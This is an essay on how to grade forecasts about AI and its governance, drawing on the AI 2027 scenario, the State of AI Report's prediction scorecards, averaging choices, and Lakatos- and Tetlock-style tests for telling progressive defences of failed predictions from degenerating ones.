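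A story this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. Graders therefore have to assess each claim separately.

AI Futures Project's first assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It covered benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the behaviour of AI models, but graded no claims about government action. Two months later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared several such claims with events. FutureSearch co-wrote the timelines forecast published with the scenario, so it is not fully independent. The table also includes a claim about China that AI Futures Project assessed in August.

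| Claim in the scenario | What happened | Problem for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| In early 2026 the Defense Department "quietly but significantly" expands its contracts with the leading AI company | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026 | The claim gives no amount, and outsiders might not see a quiet expansion |
| The government threatens to use the Defense Production Act to consolidate AI resources | The defense secretary threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic | The law is the same but the purpose is different |
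| In 2027, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or lose their jobs | The Pentagon blacklisted a whole company built around AI safety | The target is different, and the claim isn't due yet |
| In mid-2026 the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects | The project's forecasters had seen no sign of it by August 2026 | It could happen in secret |

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the most striking match. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, claimed the Act would let the government compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The company was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Few people in April 2025 would have expected such a threat within a year, so the scenario deserves some credit.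 But the threat arose from a dispute over what the military may do with a model, which is quite different from the scenario's plan to concentrate the country's AI resources.

FutureSearch treats the first three cases as parallels and admits that a story is hard to score for accuracy. AI Futures Project judged the Chinese section of the scenario "more of a miss". So far, a strict grader would find no clear hit among the four claims, while a lenient one might count three. The scenario could have prevented much of this disagreement with wording such as "By 30 June 2026, public spending records will show that the Defense Department has committed at least $500 million to one developer of frontier models." This claim would leave out secret contracts, but it could be shown to be false.

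Other people have tried to grade the scenario more systematically. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* is a betting market whose creator avoids questions that can't be resolved accurately. One listing showed a 9% chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) tracks 53 claims and argues that those about safety, security and governance are coming true early, while most of those about AI's abilities are running late. But its six categories ("confirmed", "ahead", "on track", "behind", "emerging" and "not yet testable") don't include "wrong", so a claim that fails completely can only be graded "behind".

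### Grading the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has a longer record, and its predictions are short enough to grade. Through its 2026 edition, it graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The ten predictions from the 2025 edition had the fewest full hits, with two hits, five partials and three misses. The 2018 edition scored slightly lower if partials count as half a hit.

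One of the ten predictions was that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The president's order of December 2025 uses lawsuits and pressure on funding against state laws rather than banning them. Before the grading, State of AI said that a Supreme Court ruling against the order would be a hit and that injunctions from lower courts alone would support a partial. The prediction would be a miss if the administration's lawsuits succeeded or didn't reach the Supreme Court in time. The 2026 edition graded the prediction as a partial but identified no such Supreme Court ruling and mentioned no injunctions, so the prediction looks like a miss by the criteria set beforehand.

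Manifold's *SOAI#10*, a market on how the report would grade this prediction, words it as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation", without mentioning the Supreme Court. Traders who relied on that wording were betting on a prediction that was much easier to fulfil. The market's price at one point implied an 82% chance of Yes.

Two other partial grades were also generous. The report had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, but it graded this in October, before the November vote. Leaving the prediction open for another month would have been better. The report had also predicted that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. This received a partial grade because the UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September, but the Council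 had already debated AI in 2023, so another discussion was much more likely than the event predicted.

The State of AI Report's grading has sometimes been strict. The report gave its 2024 predictions five out of ten, but the blog post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who thought it could have defended a seven or eight. Outsiders can dispute the grades because the report publishes a reason for each one.

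The nine open predictions for 2027 vary widely in quality. One is that an American state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents, which anyone could check by reading the law. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI and leaves unclear whether someone has to build, announce or release it. The scorecard also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

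### How the choice of claims changes the score

The table regroups the State of AI Report's own verdicts. A partly correct forecast gets no credit in the fifth column and half credit in the last.

| Predictions counted | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| The 10 from 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| The 7 labelled "policy" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
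| The 14 labelled "policy" or "geopolitics" | 5 | 5 | 4 | 36% | 54% |
| The 11 about what a government or international body would do | 2 | 5 | 4 | 18% | 41% |

The last group does not follow the report's labels. It leaves out a Chinese laboratory's research breakthrough, which the report files under geopolitics, and includes a trade dispute over chips, which the report files under hardware. A supporter of the report's governance forecasts could quote 64%, and a critic could quote 18%. One of the two hits in the last group was less impressive than the other because it predicted that global AI governance would make little progress.

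The success rate drawn from the tracker's verdicts on *AI 2027* depends just as much on how the claims are counted. Of the 53 claims, 14 (26%) are confirmed. Adding those that are ahead or on track makes 27 (51%). The rate rises to 61% if the nine claims that nobody can test yet are left out, and to 87% if the 13 that are still "emerging" are also left out.

The scenario's team faced a similar choice in February. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so it averaged within categories first and reported a pace of 65%. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75%, and their median was 84%. The team explained its choice and published the alternatives, as every grader should. In August it put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions, so the two assessments are not directly comparable.

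A grader can avoid most of these problems by listing every claim and choosing an averaging method before checking any of the claims. Claims that are too vague to grade should stay on the list, with their total reported separately. If 20 of 50 claims are too vague, readers should know that when they see a score for the other 30.

### Excuses and good explanations

A prediction may fail because an auxiliary assumption is wrong, not the theory, so a forecaster is sometimes right to defend the theory after a miss. To tell good defences from bad ones, the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only protects the theory from the failure.

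In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, he proposed another planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's path without it. Both proposals were legitimate when Le Verrier made them, because each predicted where astronomers would find a planet. But continuing to believe in Vulcan after decades of failed searches would have protected Newton's theory without predicting anything.

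Forecasters of AI governance can apply the same test to the usual defences.

The most common defence of a failed prediction is that it was wrong only about timing. The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report counts being early as a miss. Forecasters who want credit for the direction should publish a new date and a reason for the delay that has another testable implication. They should also review all their old predictions, since it is easy to remember the misses that later came true and forget the rest.

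Other forecasters defend a miss by saying that the event nearly happened. Tetlock and colleagues tested this defence on their nuclear forecasts. They imagined a nuclear war, which would have cost the experts their lead, and also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, which widened the lead. Such changes are fair only if forecasters consider those that hurt them as well as those that help. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting that a bill would pass when it failed by one vote should also give up some credit when a bill they expected to pass does so by one vote.

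A forecaster can reasonably blame a failed forecast on an outside shock, such as a war or a pandemic, if the shock's effects can be separated from errors in the theory. Suppose someone predicts that ten countries will set up AI regulators by 2028, and then a financial crisis hits Asia and fewer do. If the crisis is to blame, the countries outside Asia should still have set up regulators as expected. But forecasters rarely mention the shocks that made their forecasts come true. Some shock also happens in most decades, so a long-range forecast should already allow for one.

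Unmet conditions excuse a forecast only if the forecaster stated them beforehand. A failed forecast still counts as wrong if the forecaster added "assuming no change of president" only after the election.

People also blame the measure when a forecast fails. The biggest error that AI Futures Project found in August was in its prediction of how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. A survey showed no increase, and the project wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI did seem more prominent than a year before. The measure may have been poor, but this defence will be progressive only if the project names a replacement and predicts its next value.

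The project responded better to a different error. Lifland and colleagues reported in November that, if METR's estimates were right, AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They published several possible reasons for the model's failure, admitted they had reached no strong conclusions, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The new forecasts could turn out to be wrong within about a year.

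### Scorecards for rival schools

An individual forecaster can quietly forget a miss, and members of a school of thought can do so even more easily because they can say that somebody else made the prediction. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets" on the questions that divide them and use "Lakatosian scorecards" to give each other a reason to honour the bets.

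The schools stake their reputations instead of money. Each school states how likely an outcome is under each theory, and Bayes' rule then determines how far the school should change its mind. Agreeing on this beforehand matters because, in research described in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who lost such bets tended to change their minds much less than their own earlier answers required.

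Suppose one school thinks that a serious AI accident will lead the United States to restrict AI, and another thinks that rivalry with China will prevent this. A scorecard for the first school might look like this:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bet | Within a year of the next serious accident, a law will limit the release of advanced models: 60% if this school is right, 15% if its rival is |
| Confidence before | 80% |
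| Outcome | No law |
| Confidence the school should now have | 65% |
| Confidence it reports | 78% |
| Defence | An election campaign delayed the bill |
| New prediction | After the next accident outside an election year, Congress will pass such a law within six months: 75% |

If the new prediction comes true, the defence was progressive and the school can justify keeping some of the confidence it should otherwise have given up. If it fails, the school has to accept the original reduction and a further one for the second bet. Three independent losses on the terms of the first bet should lower its confidence from 80% to 29%. A school that finds a separate excuse for each loss could stay near 80% indefinitely, but a scorecard lets everyone see how many excuses it has made.

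The schools may find it as hard to agree on decisive questions as the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project did. Members of a school also have different views, so each school should name the people who will speak for it before the first bet. Otherwise, members of the losing school can say they never agreed to the bet.
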